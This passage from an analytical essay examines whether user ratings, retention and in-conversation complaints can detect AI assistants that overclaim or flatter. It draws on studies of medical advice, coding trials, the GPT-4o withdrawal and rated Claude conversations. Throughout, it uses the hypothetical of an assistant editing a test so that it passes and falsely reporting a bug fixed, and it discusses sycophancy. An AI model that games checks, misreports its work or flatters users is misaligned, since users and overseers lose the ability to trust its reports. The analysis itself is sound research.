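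Experiments that ask people to judge individual answers have had mixed results. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed participants answers to questions patients had posted on a health website. Participants considered 81% of the doctors' answers valid, compared with 87% of the AI answers that physicians had rated low in accuracy. They were about equally willing to follow either. The AI answers came from GPT-3, an old model, and the low-accuracy group included answers that the physicians had only doubted. The doctors' answers were also harder to understand, which may have lowered their ratings.

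*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found users to be more discerning. In the study, 115 people judged ten accurate and five inaccurate pieces of chatbot advice. On average, 58% of participants rejected the inaccurate advice and 14% rejected the accurate advice. If users were as discerning in real life, an assistant would lose far more trust by being wrong than by being right, which is necessary to deter inaccurate advice.

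However, the survey asked people directly whether each piece of advice was accurate, which a parent with a feverish child at night may not ask. Only 42% of participants rejected the inaccurate advice on chest pain, compared with 77% for heartburn. These differences are only suggestive, because the survey included just one inaccurate answer per complaint and Denecke and Gabarron labelled the answers themselves without asking a clinician.

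A doctor can assess AI health advice that a patient is unable to judge. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports that users seldom sided with the AI when it disagreed with their physician, and that most looked for clarification. But doctors can assess the advice only if they hear about it. In *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases*, a survey of 115 patients and relatives, 78% had never discussed AI-generated health information with a professional.

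### Personal advice that people follow

It is even harder to judge whether advice about a career or a relationship helped, because nobody can mark it right or wrong. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied how such advice affects people over a few weeks. The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests.

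Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the assistant's advice. Participants did not become much more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% followed advice even when a separate model rated its stakes high or very high, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggested action was.

Their well-being was no better at that point than that of people who had talked about hobbies, and right after the conversation it had been slightly worse. People who followed the advice rated it about one point higher out of five for making them feel better than people who did not follow it, but the control group showed the same difference for advice about hobbies. A user who follows the assistant's advice and then feels better has good reason to credit the assistant, and cannot know that a chat about hobbies might have helped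 her as much.

The study had no group without a chatbot, so both kinds of conversation may have helped, or neither may have. Participants also self-reported whether they had followed the advice. The study mostly found a missing benefit rather than an injury, and only 0.09% of the assistant's messages contained potentially harmful advice, which a filter replaced before anyone saw it.

Participants were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which does not fit the idea that users simply reward agreement. In an exploratory analysis, however, they were also more likely to follow it when the assistant had flattered them.

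### When users do catch errors

Users can catch some errors, especially those with visible consequences or in subjects they know. A programmer notices at once if her program crashes. Some of Bean and colleagues' participants steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes, and one withheld a symptom to test whether the diagnosis would fit it. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. Those participants could judge the argument without knowing the right answer.

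Expertise helps users notice errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model, and found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. They caught most of these errors, many of them mild, and AMIE corrected itself when they asked about them. A patient would have been unlikely to notice that a response described a feature that was not in the heart scan.

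Experience with chatbots differs from knowledge of the subject. Denecke and Gabarron found that participants' trust in the answers was not significantly related to their earlier use of chatbots for medical advice or their confidence in understanding health information. In Luettgau and colleagues' study, experienced chatbot users were slightly more likely to follow the advice. They may have been better at getting good advice, but there is no sign that practice made them warier. Wen and colleagues also found that training models on human approval can make them harder to check.

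Even experts notice only some kinds of shortfall. The developers in METR's study knew their projects well enough to spot faulty code, and the changes that the projects accepted rarely contained mistakes. But the developers could not tell from this knowledge how long the same work would have taken without AI.

### Is a harm that nobody notices a small one?

Defenders of user feedback could reply that a harm people don't notice in months of using an assistant cannot matter much, and in some of these cases that is a fair point. The shop owner can do without the missing dollar, and a user whose conversation helps no more than a chat about hobbies is roughly as well off as before. The developers in METR's trial may even have benefited. The trial measured their time, not their effort, and a task that feels easier could be worth the extra time.

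When users cannot see how they would have done without the assistant, the size of a harm has much less to do with whether they notice it than the reply assumes. A 19% slowdown on a two-hour task is 23 minutes, which cost METR $57 at the rate it paid. A programmer with 1,000 hours of such work a year would lose 190 hours, or almost five working weeks, without any single task seeming slow. At the low end of the confidence interval, she would lose only 20 hours, and with newer tools she probably gains time. But she could not have learned which of these was true from the developers' impressions. The students likewise did not attribute their 17% lower exam grade to the assistant, although the loss was not small.

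Small harms also add up. Half a minute of unnecessary reading in each of 20 answers a day comes to about 42 hours over 250 working days, which is roughly a working week. Many people would object to losing that much time, but few would stop using an assistant because one answer took half a minute too long to read.

Medical advice poses a different problem because the most serious harms are rare. Suppose a person asks an assistant about 50 symptoms over several years, and only the last is an emergency. If the assistant underrates half of all emergencies, as ChatGPT Health did in the test, she has an even chance of getting a dangerous answer to that question. She would have had no warning from the previous 49 conversations. Until then, she would have rated the assistant highly and recommended it to friends, and her use would have counted as a success in an A/B test lasting a few months.

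When the harm falls on someone else, its size may not affect whether the user notices it. Suppose a user sends a colleague 600 lines of bad code written by an assistant, and the colleague spends his afternoon on it. He knows how much time he lost, but the assistant's developer does not count him as a user of that conversation. His displeasure reaches the developer only if he can persuade the user to complain or switch assistants.

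## Why disappointed users may stay and satisfied ones may leave

Suppose the shop owner opens the test file that same afternoon and sees that the assistant changed 81 to 80. She may still keep her subscription, and she may be right to. The earlier calculation of the penalty probability used invented figures for the share of users who blame the assistant when they notice an overclaim (half) and the share of those who then leave (a fifth). Recent research on users shows what raises or lowers these shares but seldom measures them directly.

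### What return measures

A user who returns has decided that the whole service is worth more to her than the best alternative, after counting the trouble of switching. Suppose an assistant saves her ten hours of work a month but she loses two to its false reports, a net gain of eight. If the best rival never overclaims but saves only seven hours, she would lose an hour a month by switching. She is better off staying even if she catches every false report, and in that case the developer loses nothing by overclaiming.

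If an honest rival would save her ten hours a month, she has a reason to leave, but she gains only two hours a month by switching. If the move takes six hours, she needs three months to recover that time. If the rival saves her only half an hour more each month, she needs a year, and by then both companies will probably have released something new.

An A/B test can detect some of this harm. Suppose 1,000 users get an overclaiming version worth eight hours a month to each of them, and another 1,000 get an honest version worth ten. For 950 people in each group, the best alternative is worth less than eight hours, so they stay with either version. For the other 50 it is worth nine, so they keep the honest version but leave the overclaiming one. Retention is therefore 100% for the honest version and 95% for the overclaiming one. The first group loses up to 2,000 hours a month because of the false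 reports, but the developer sees only 50 departures. If everyone's best alternative were worth less than eight hours, both versions would keep all their users and the test would show no difference.

### Blaming the prompt

The shop owner asked the assistant to fix a bug, and she may blame herself for never telling it to leave the tests alone.

Users do think this way, although it is hard to say how often. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) analysed how 897 users of generative AI described its failures. It had to add "erroneous prompting" to an existing list of failure types, to cover cases in which the user's instructions were vague or wrong for the task. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants judged scenarios in which an AI behaved badly towards someone else. Some blamed the human in every scenario, and the more experienced participants often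 blamed poor prompting. If experienced users are quicker to blame the prompt, the people best able to notice a fault may be among the more forgiving. However, judging a stranger's prompt is easier than judging one's own, and other participants blamed the programmer.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply. Participants readily objected to an overconfident tone and to unfounded agreement. They were more likely to miss flattery and long-windedness, or to accept them as normal, especially when they relied on the AI and doubted their own judgement. They blamed the company, the model or the user, and often said responsibility was shared or unclear.

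Much of this self-blame is probably undeserved. *Should I Give Up Now?* (2024) found that ChatGPT's failures in software work persisted even when the prompts were well formed. The models have improved a great deal since, so the finding may be a poor guide to today's failure rates.

Self-blame can also keep the complaint from reaching the developer. A user who thinks she gave poor instructions will add "do not edit the tests" to her next request. If that works, her problem is solved, but the assistant keeps editing tests for users who haven't learned to add that instruction.

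An assistant can reduce the blame it receives by apologising, even after a user has caught its error. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, cites earlier research in which robots that accepted responsibility for an error kept more of people's trust than robots that shifted the blame. An apology requires almost nothing from the developer and does not make the assistant's next report more accurate.

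### When the alternatives have the same fault

A user who expects every assistant to overclaim has no reason to switch over it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed AI users in late 2025, mostly through Reddit and professional networks. In 329 written answers, hallucination (the invention of facts) and content filtering were the most common frustrations across all the assistants. Satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek did not differ significantly. The respondents were volunteers, mainly technology professionals and students, and the survey did not measure how often each assistant was wrong.

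Parikh's tests of false reports showed that some assistants are more honest than others. A user could therefore gain by switching if she knew which of two assistants was more honest about her kind of work, but she would have to find that out by catching errors in both.

People may trust one assistant more but mainly use another. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American AI users through the online panel Prolific. Zou works at the company Profound but collected the data independently of the assistants' developers. Among the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59% put Claude higher. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users, and Claude for 7%. The comparison is loose because many users had no opinion of Claude, and the trust questions were more about the handling of personal information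 than the accuracy of answers.

### Leaving for some tasks but not for others

Many people already use several assistants, which ought to make it easy to punish a bad one. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that roughly 50% of American adults used at least one in February 2026. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the shares for seven products, from 44% for ChatGPT to 3% for Character.ai. These shares add up to 116%, so the average chatbot user has used about 2.3 of the seven. In Awan and colleagues' more enthusiastic sample, 82% of 170 people used two or more, and the researchers conclude that switching costs are negligible.

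Zou distinguishes between trying a second assistant and relying on it. Four in five users had tried another, but only about 43% named different main assistants for different kinds of task. Claude, for example, was the main assistant for 33% of coding work, nearly five times its overall share.

Using several assistants makes retention a weaker signal. If the shop owner moves her coding to a rival but still asks the first assistant for recipes, its developer counts her as retained. Usage data would show that she uses the assistant less and no longer for coding, but the developer would still have to guess why. Having several assistants does help her notice faults, since she can compare their answers.

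Usage data also raise doubts about how freely people switch. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied three months of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers and apps can choose among hundreds of models through one connection. New models won users within weeks, and popular coding apps used several at once. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew users from Anthropic's previous Sonnet, with no obvious loss to rival companies. Demand for it stayed strong even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much per input token and scored higher on a coding benchmark. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the benchmark missed, or that brand and integration with particular tools kept users from switching. His data exclude ChatGPT's own app and cannot separate these explanations.

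Consumers do change their preferences over months. eMarketer's *Consumers' preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT's lead* (2026) reports YouGov surveys in which the share of American users who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 percentage points between February and July 2026, while Gemini's rose by 6.8. Developers therefore have reason to fear losing customers, but the figures do not show whether honesty, price or a new feature caused the shift.

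### Memory, habit and the employer's choice

An assistant that remembers past conversations becomes more useful over time, and a user who leaves has to start again. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls memory the most potent form of lock-in so far. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving is hard partly for psychological reasons when people have confided in an assistant, and that a right to take their history elsewhere would make leaving easier. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how many people stay for this reason.

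The one experiment that bears on this suggests that habit matters more than the information a model has about its user. *Tailored to you* had 992 people discuss relationships with a model on five consecutive days. One group's model had a memory of the earlier conversations, another's had information from a survey, and a third's had no information about the user. How competent, useful and close the model seemed depended more on repeated use than on this information. However, the study measured impressions, not willingness to switch, and five days is a short time for a memory to become valuable. The researchers also work at Google DeepMind, which develops such products.

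In Zou's survey, people who mainly used Gemini reported the lowest switching costs of any group, but still put them at 2.9 on a five-point scale. This is consistent with what Awan and colleagues found about people using several assistants, because someone can easily open a second app and still find it hard to move a year of projects and preferences into it.

Some users cannot leave because they did not choose the assistant. Zou found that only 28% of paid plans among Microsoft Copilot users were personal, and an employer or school provided the rest. Among ChatGPT users, 79% were personal. An employee who distrusts Copilot has no subscription to cancel, though she can use it less or complain to her manager.

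### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users can also punish a developer for removing an assistant they found agreeable. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default in ChatGPT and withdrew GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. OpenAI had already reversed GPT-4o's April update because it flattered users, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as people-pleasing even without that update.

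Within hours, thousands of users posted petitions and protests. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend. Some users had given it a name and said the same character could not exist on another model. About 13% described a practical loss, such as a creative business built around GPT-4o's way of working. Others objected mainly to having no choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters felt but not how common those feelings were.

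The dispute continued after GPT-4o returned. In September, Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". It also said their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

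That share is small, but it understates how many people cared. Roughly 900 million people used ChatGPT each week around that time, and 0.1% of them is 900,000, though OpenAI did not specify which total it meant. Most users could not choose GPT-4o because only subscribers had access. If one user in twenty had the option, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

Protests grew again and peaked around the February withdrawal. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, to sort them. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o (a post could have two), 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement.

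Few protesters wrote about leaving, and only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Lai's explanation is that people who believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o could not take it to a competitor, so they could only protest. However, in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported on users making their own substitutes in the days before the withdrawal.

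The protesters asked for warmth, creativity and a choice of model, so it would be unfair to conclude that they wanted to be misled. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) even disputes that the later models were less empathetic. But warmth and accuracy can be hard to separate in training. Shi and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and others in which making models warmer also made them more sycophantic and less reliable. A developer responding to demand for warmth may therefore unintentionally bring back some of the flattery.

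Honesty stops benefiting a developer when users punish it as readily as dishonesty. GPT-4o's supporters did not need to cancel their subscriptions to have this effect. A vocal minority got the withdrawn model restored within days, while a user who quietly loses two hours a month to an assistant's false reports puts no comparable pressure on the developer.

### What three months of retention can reveal

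Those who think users penalise bad assistants can answer that a company should ignore such outbursts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and first impressions, and check which users remain after three months. By then, users have had time to notice bad work, and the company can see whether they came back, whereas participants in Cheng and colleagues' study only said that they would.

Whether the answer succeeds depends on when the user learns the truth. The last column below contains predictions based on the reasoning so far, not measurements:

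| Overclaim | When the user learns the truth | Likely effect on three-month retention |
|---|---|---|
| "The program runs", when it crashes | The same day | Falls if this happens often and a rival does better |
| "The discount bug is fixed" | A month later, from the accountant | Falls slightly if she traces the fault to the assistant |
| "I ran all the tests", when it ran none and the code happens to work | Probably never | None |
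| "Your site has no security holes" | After a break-in, perhaps years later | None, or a rise because she feels reassured |
| "You were right in that quarrel" | Perhaps never | May rise |

Long-run retention is therefore better than a single rating at catching overclaims that come to light within weeks, as many do in programming, but it does little to catch claims that nobody checks. A longer period also doesn't always reduce the appeal of an agreeable assistant. Many of GPT-4o's defenders described a relationship that had grown through long use, and they would have counted as successes in any retention figure. But they were an unusual group, and most users had moved to newer models by January.

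Small effects are also hard to detect. Suppose 60% of users are still active after three months, and a particular overclaim drives away one more user in a thousand. By the usual statistical standards, an A/B test would need about 3.8 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI has enough users to run that test, unlike a small company. Even then, the result would show only that one version loses more people, not that false reports were the reason.

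Developers may not wait for long-term results either. Less than six months after GPT-5 appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and moved most usage to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) records that GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March. A three-month test that starts when a model is released can end after its successor is out. The company can apply the results to later models, but it has to judge the current one on its first days or weeks, when a pleasing answer counts for more.

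### Businesses that measure before they renew

A company that buys an assistant for its staff has more to gain from checking the assistant's reports than any one user. If false reports waste two hours of each user's time a month, an individual loses 24 hours a year and a company with 200 programmers loses 4,800. At $75 an hour, the company loses $360,000, which is easily enough to pay someone to look into it. The assistant's developer also has more to lose, because 200 subscriptions end at once if the company cancels.

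The company can also measure effects that its employees cannot see. METR's first trial, with 246 tasks, estimated the slowdown only to within a range of 2% to 39%. If each of the 200 programmers did ten similar tasks a month, the company could compare 2,000 tasks in a month. With the same variation between tasks, the range would shrink from 37 percentage points to about 13. A yearly renewal would also leave time for late faults to appear, such as bugs that customers report months after a release.

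Businesses do change suppliers. Awan and colleagues mention a survey of 150 technical leaders that the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures ran in mid-2025. It found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in the business market and that most organisations used several models. The survey doesn't show that buyers had measured anything before they switched.

A manager who tries to measure the effect of AI by ordering half of the staff to work without it may meet the same resistance METR did in its second experiment. Counting how many employees log in, or asking them whether the tool saves time, is much easier. The programmers in METR's first trial would have said that it did, and an employer relying on their answers would have renewed the subscription.

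## What thumbs and ratings measure

A developer can tell from a renewal that a customer stayed, but not whether the assistant's reports to her were true. Ratings could provide that information, because a user can rate a particular conversation on the day it takes place. But ratings discourage overclaiming only if the developer can tell complaints about false claims from other complaints, which is the third premise.

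### When a rating is evidence about honesty

A feedback signal is a *valid* measure of honesty if overclaiming causes it to fall. Suppose one answer in ten overclaims, and users press thumbs-down on 5% of the overclaims and 4% of the honest answers. Out of 10,000 answers, 50 overclaims and 360 honest answers then get a thumbs-down. A developer who read all 410 would find that 12% were overclaims, hardly more than the 10% found by reading answers at random. If users pressed thumbs-down on 20% of the overclaims instead, overclaims would make up 36% of the answers marked down.

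*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) models a marketplace where AI merchants describe their products. It uses the same two rates: the probability that a misled buyer complains and the probability that a satisfied buyer does. The marketplace does not penalise merchants for complaints below a certain level, because some complaints come from satisfied buyers.

A company with millions of ratings could easily detect the difference between rates of 5% and 4%. But to calculate those rates, it would first have to know which answers were overclaims, and it cannot learn that from the thumbs.

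The reason for a fall in ratings matters because reports that overclaim may have other faults. If false reports tend to be long and users mark them down for their length, the developer can restore its ratings by shortening the reports without removing the false claims.

### Who rates, when and for what

Only some users rate answers, and Anthropic warns that those who rate Claude may not be representative and that very good and very bad conversations are probably over-represented. Pressing either thumb also shares the full text of the conversation with Anthropic, so a lawyer who catches the assistant inventing a clause in a client's contract has a good reason not to rate the answer.

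Users also tend to rate an answer before they see the results of acting on it. The shop owner would have had to find a month-old conversation to change her thumbs-up after her accountant called, and few people would do that.

A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down reflects correctness, tone and length together. Suppose one assistant admits in three curt lines that it could not fix a bug, and another falsely claims in a friendly, well-organised page that it did. Users may prefer the second answer for its manner alone. If some mark it down for its length, its rating falls for a reason unrelated to honesty.

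Even when a user gives an overclaim a thumbs-down, the developer may not find the fault. If the shop owner discovers the wrong price and presses the button without commenting, one of the developer's employees who opens the conversation will see a request to fix a discount, some edited files and a true statement that all tests pass. Unless he works out the discount himself, he may conclude that she was unhappy with the speed.

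### Half a million rated conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how people rated conversations with Claude that could have harmed their judgement. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, sampled 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up.

The researchers looked for conversations that risked leading users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations with no apparent risk, such as purely technical ones. In a check on 5,000 rated conversations, it removed 78% of all conversations and about 12% of those with a moderate or severe risk.

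Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. In one example from the grading instructions, a user thinks his neighbour is spying on him through his smart TV. An assistant that calls this entirely possible and advises him to unplug the set creates a moderate risk. On 50 conversations that people had also graded, Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one grade 96% of the time.

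For conversations with a moderate or severe risk, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. The table compares the ratings with the average for the whole sample:

| What Opus found | Example | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of false beliefs | The assistant confirms that relatives are conspiring against the user | Above average |
| Risk of borrowed value judgements | It declares a partner "toxic" when the user asks who is right | Above average |
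| Risk of actions against the user's values | It writes every message to a romantic interest, word for word | Above average |
| Signs that the user adopted a false belief | "You've opened my eyes" | Above average |
| Signs that the user made a value judgement that was not her own | She resents having ignored her gut feeling | Well below average |
| Signs that the user acted against her values | "It wasn't me", about a message she sent | Well below average |

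This contrast fits the view that feedback penalises only the harm users notice. A woman who comes to believe that her relatives are conspiring against her has no reason to give a low rating to the assistant that agreed with her. But if a man sends his girlfriend a message the assistant wrote and she blocks him, he notices the harm almost at once.

However, Opus identified these cases partly by how users felt about them. The signs of acting against one's values often included regret, and the signs of a new false belief included thanks, so it is unsurprising that users who wrote that they regretted a message gave a thumbs-down and grateful users gave a thumbs-up. Users who regretted something but never returned to the conversation to say so are not counted as regretful, and any thumbs-up they gave still counts. The result for value judgements deserves the least weight, because the researchers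 found no clear examples to check that part of the classification against.

The higher ratings for risky conversations have a similar weakness. Under the grading instructions, a user's objections are a reason to lower the grade, so Opus was less likely to count a conversation as risky if the user argued with the assistant and then marked it down. This may explain some of the difference in ratings, though nobody has measured how much.

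Sharma and colleagues point out two further limits. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so it may reflect a part that carried no risk. They also had no comparison responses, so they don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer to the same question. The pattern was similar in every subject area, so they can rule out one explanation, that people rate relationship advice more kindly than code.

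Some of the approval may be reasonable. A user who asks for help with a difficult message and likes the draft got what she wanted, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. But the ratings suggest that users did not find these risks obvious and unpleasant, because risky conversations did not score below average.

The study covers overclaims of certainty but does not show how people rate false reports about work, because its instructions exclude failed tasks such as incorrect code. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the risk of false beliefs came most often from flattering agreement, then from precise statements about things nobody could know, such as another person's hidden feelings. Claude seldom invented facts outright.

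Approval rates are hard to interpret. The monthly share of thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while conversations with moderate or severe risks became more common. These conversations can explain only a small part of the rise, because they stayed below 10% of the sample. Even if their share had grown from zero to 10% and all of them had received a thumbs-up, an approval rate of 80% would have risen only to 82%.

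Better models probably explain some of the rest, but software conversations also made up a smaller share of the sample by the end. The researchers suggest that fewer users may have had basic failures to complain about, or that a different group of people may have started to rate. A developer watching only the approval rate would have seen it rise 11 points without learning which of these had happened.

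### What a preference model did with the same risks

Developers can combine people's preferences with other standards in a preference model instead of using raw thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations that ended with a request for validation or direction. They kept the 360 most likely to produce a risky answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Opus marked every answer as risky or not.

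The test took increasingly large groups of answers and selected the one the preference model scored highest in each. The scores have no influence in a group of one, but in a group of 32 they determine which answer is selected. The share of risky answers among those selected would rise with group size if the model tended to score them higher than other answers, and fall if it tended to score them lower, but the share barely changed.

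This result is better than one might expect from the thumbs data, since users had rated risky conversations above average. It suggests that a developer can remove much of the bias in raw approval by adding other standards. But the preference model did little to make risky answers rarer, so a developer that relied on it would leave the assistant's original rate of risky answers roughly unchanged.

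The experiment is only indirect evidence about filtering, because Sharma and colleagues did not train one preference model on raw thumbs and another on filtered ones. The two results also measure different things, since the thumbs came from different people rating different conversations, while the preference model compared answers to the same request.

Some of the answers that Opus marked as risky also seem harmless. In one example, a tired user with a report due at five has not eaten by one o'clock and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both answers advise eating first and then returning to the report. The preference model gave 0.838 to the answer that told the user what to do and −0.139 to the one that left the decision to the user. Many people in that position would also prefer the first. Sharma and colleagues also found that Opus sometimes classified answers differently for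 no apparent reason, or only because one of them added a phrase such as "you know best".

Anthropic has reduced sycophancy using information that did not come from ratings. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. It then created training examples for Claude Opus 4.7 based on the situations where sycophancy was most common. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance.

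### Why almost everyone gets five stars

Ratings on online marketplaces have a longer history and are even more generous than Claude's. According to *Reputation dependent pricing strategy* (2021), the median seller on eBay has 100% positive feedback, and a seller at the 10th percentile still has about 98%. In early 2017, nearly 90% of Uber trips in Chicago received five stars.

Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden call this "reputation inflation". According to *Reputation dependent pricing strategy*, their explanation is that buyers give the highest score to merely acceptable service because they know how much a bad rating can hurt a seller, and they worry that the seller will retaliate if the rating is public. Sellers can also inflate their own scores with fake purchases. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021), a study of illegal online markets, cites the same research as one of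 several works that found very high average ratings and few bad reviews on legal platforms.

When nine in ten trips get five stars, a passenger learns little about a driver from one five-star rating. A lower rating is more informative because passengers are reluctant to give one.

Most of these pressures are weaker for AI assistants. A user who presses thumbs-down does not endanger a driver's income, and the assistant cannot rate her badly in return. About one in five ratings in the Claude sample was negative, so users were willing to criticise. People who regard an assistant as a friend, as many of GPT-4o's defenders did, may be more reluctant to criticise it.

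Because thumbs ratings are private, they are more candid but less useful to other users. An eBay buyer can look up a seller's score before paying, but a thumbs-down on Claude goes only to Anthropic, so the next shop owner can't see it.

### Complaints inside the conversation

Many users who never click thumbs up or down still react in their next message. They write "that's wrong", rephrase the request, or ask for a missing label on a chart. These replies could overcome two weaknesses of thumbs, because they come from more users and often describe the fault.

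Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for these reactions in two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains everyday conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS comes from a website where people compare models, so it includes more trick questions and deliberate tests. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In longer conversations, more than half of these later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare.

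Complaints are plentiful, but software has trouble finding them. GPT-4o mini detected only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Newer models probably do better, but the task is not easy for people either. Liu and colleagues reached substantial but imperfect agreement when two of them labelled the same conversations.

Praise was an unreliable sign of quality. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were on average worse than randomly chosen ones. Many came from people who were trying to get around the model's safety rules and praised it to encourage harmful answers. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best of all, perhaps because those users had set a clear and difficult task and got a good answer. A developer that rewarded praised answers without checking what the praise was for would encourage harmful answers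 as well as good ones.

Users can also thank an assistant too early. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026), which evaluates models using conversations about code, counts a reply as positive if the user confirms that the code worked or thanks the assistant for a useful answer. The shop owner's "great, thanks!" on the day of the false report would count as positive feedback.

Refusals made up less than 3% of the responses that Liu and colleagues sampled, and they were about as common before complaints as before other messages. Users in these conversations therefore complained mainly about poor answers rather than refusals. This is encouraging for honest assistants, but declining an improper request is different from admitting a failure to fix a bug, and the study did not examine such admissions separately.

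When Liu and colleagues used the content of complaints to train a model, its performance improved on short questions that people had written for a test, but not on longer and more complex requests. They concluded that this kind of feedback is useful for understanding users but noisy as a guide for training.

### What users report well

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute that conclusion in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that complaints are useful and that researchers have underestimated them because the AI judges that score the revised answers often miss the improvement.

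They took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained, and asked two models to improve each original answer, once with the complaint and once without it. Without the complaint, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue in 70% of cases and the much smaller Qwen3-8B in 26%. With it, the figures rose to 89% and 53%.

The researchers then examined the cases where only the model that had seen the complaint fixed the problem. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint and preferred the corrected one in 34% of these cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B. A developer that lets an AI judge decide which complaints were helpful may therefore discard some of the best ones.

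The results from the real conversations are less certain for two reasons. "Resolved" meant that the new answer addressed what the user had said, even if the user was wrong, so a model given the complaint had an obvious advantage. The automatic check also agreed only weakly with human judgements, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A second experiment avoids most of this problem by using planted errors. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts is missing its condition, so it deletes every account. The automatic check agreed well with people here, at 0.81. Feedback raised the share of errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 86% to 96%, and the share that Qwen3-8B fixed from 43% to 78%. But the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback, so the experiment measures how much a complaint helps after someone has noticed an error,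 which real users would first have to do.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to separate faults in the responses from users' personal wishes. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe was not wrong. A model classified only 48% of the real complaints as ones that would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

Feedback is therefore most useful for faults that users can see and describe during the conversation, such as a program that crashes, an ignored instruction or a missing part of the answer. It can also expose an overclaim if the user sees before leaving that the result contradicts the report. If the shop owner places a test order that afternoon and writes "the price is still $80, and it should be $81", the developer learns that the report was false and what the correct price is. The developer would learn neither from a thumbs-down alone,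 and the altered test would still pass.

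## What happens when assistants are trained on user approval

Suppose a developer uses the shop owner's complaint about the $80 price, and thousands like it, to train its next model. The model may learn to fix discounts properly. It may also learn to write reports that give shop owners less reason to place a test order. Either change would reduce complaints, but the fourth premise holds only if training improves the work.

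### Two ways to raise approval

Imagine that half of a model's answers are correct, and that users approve of 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is then

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%.

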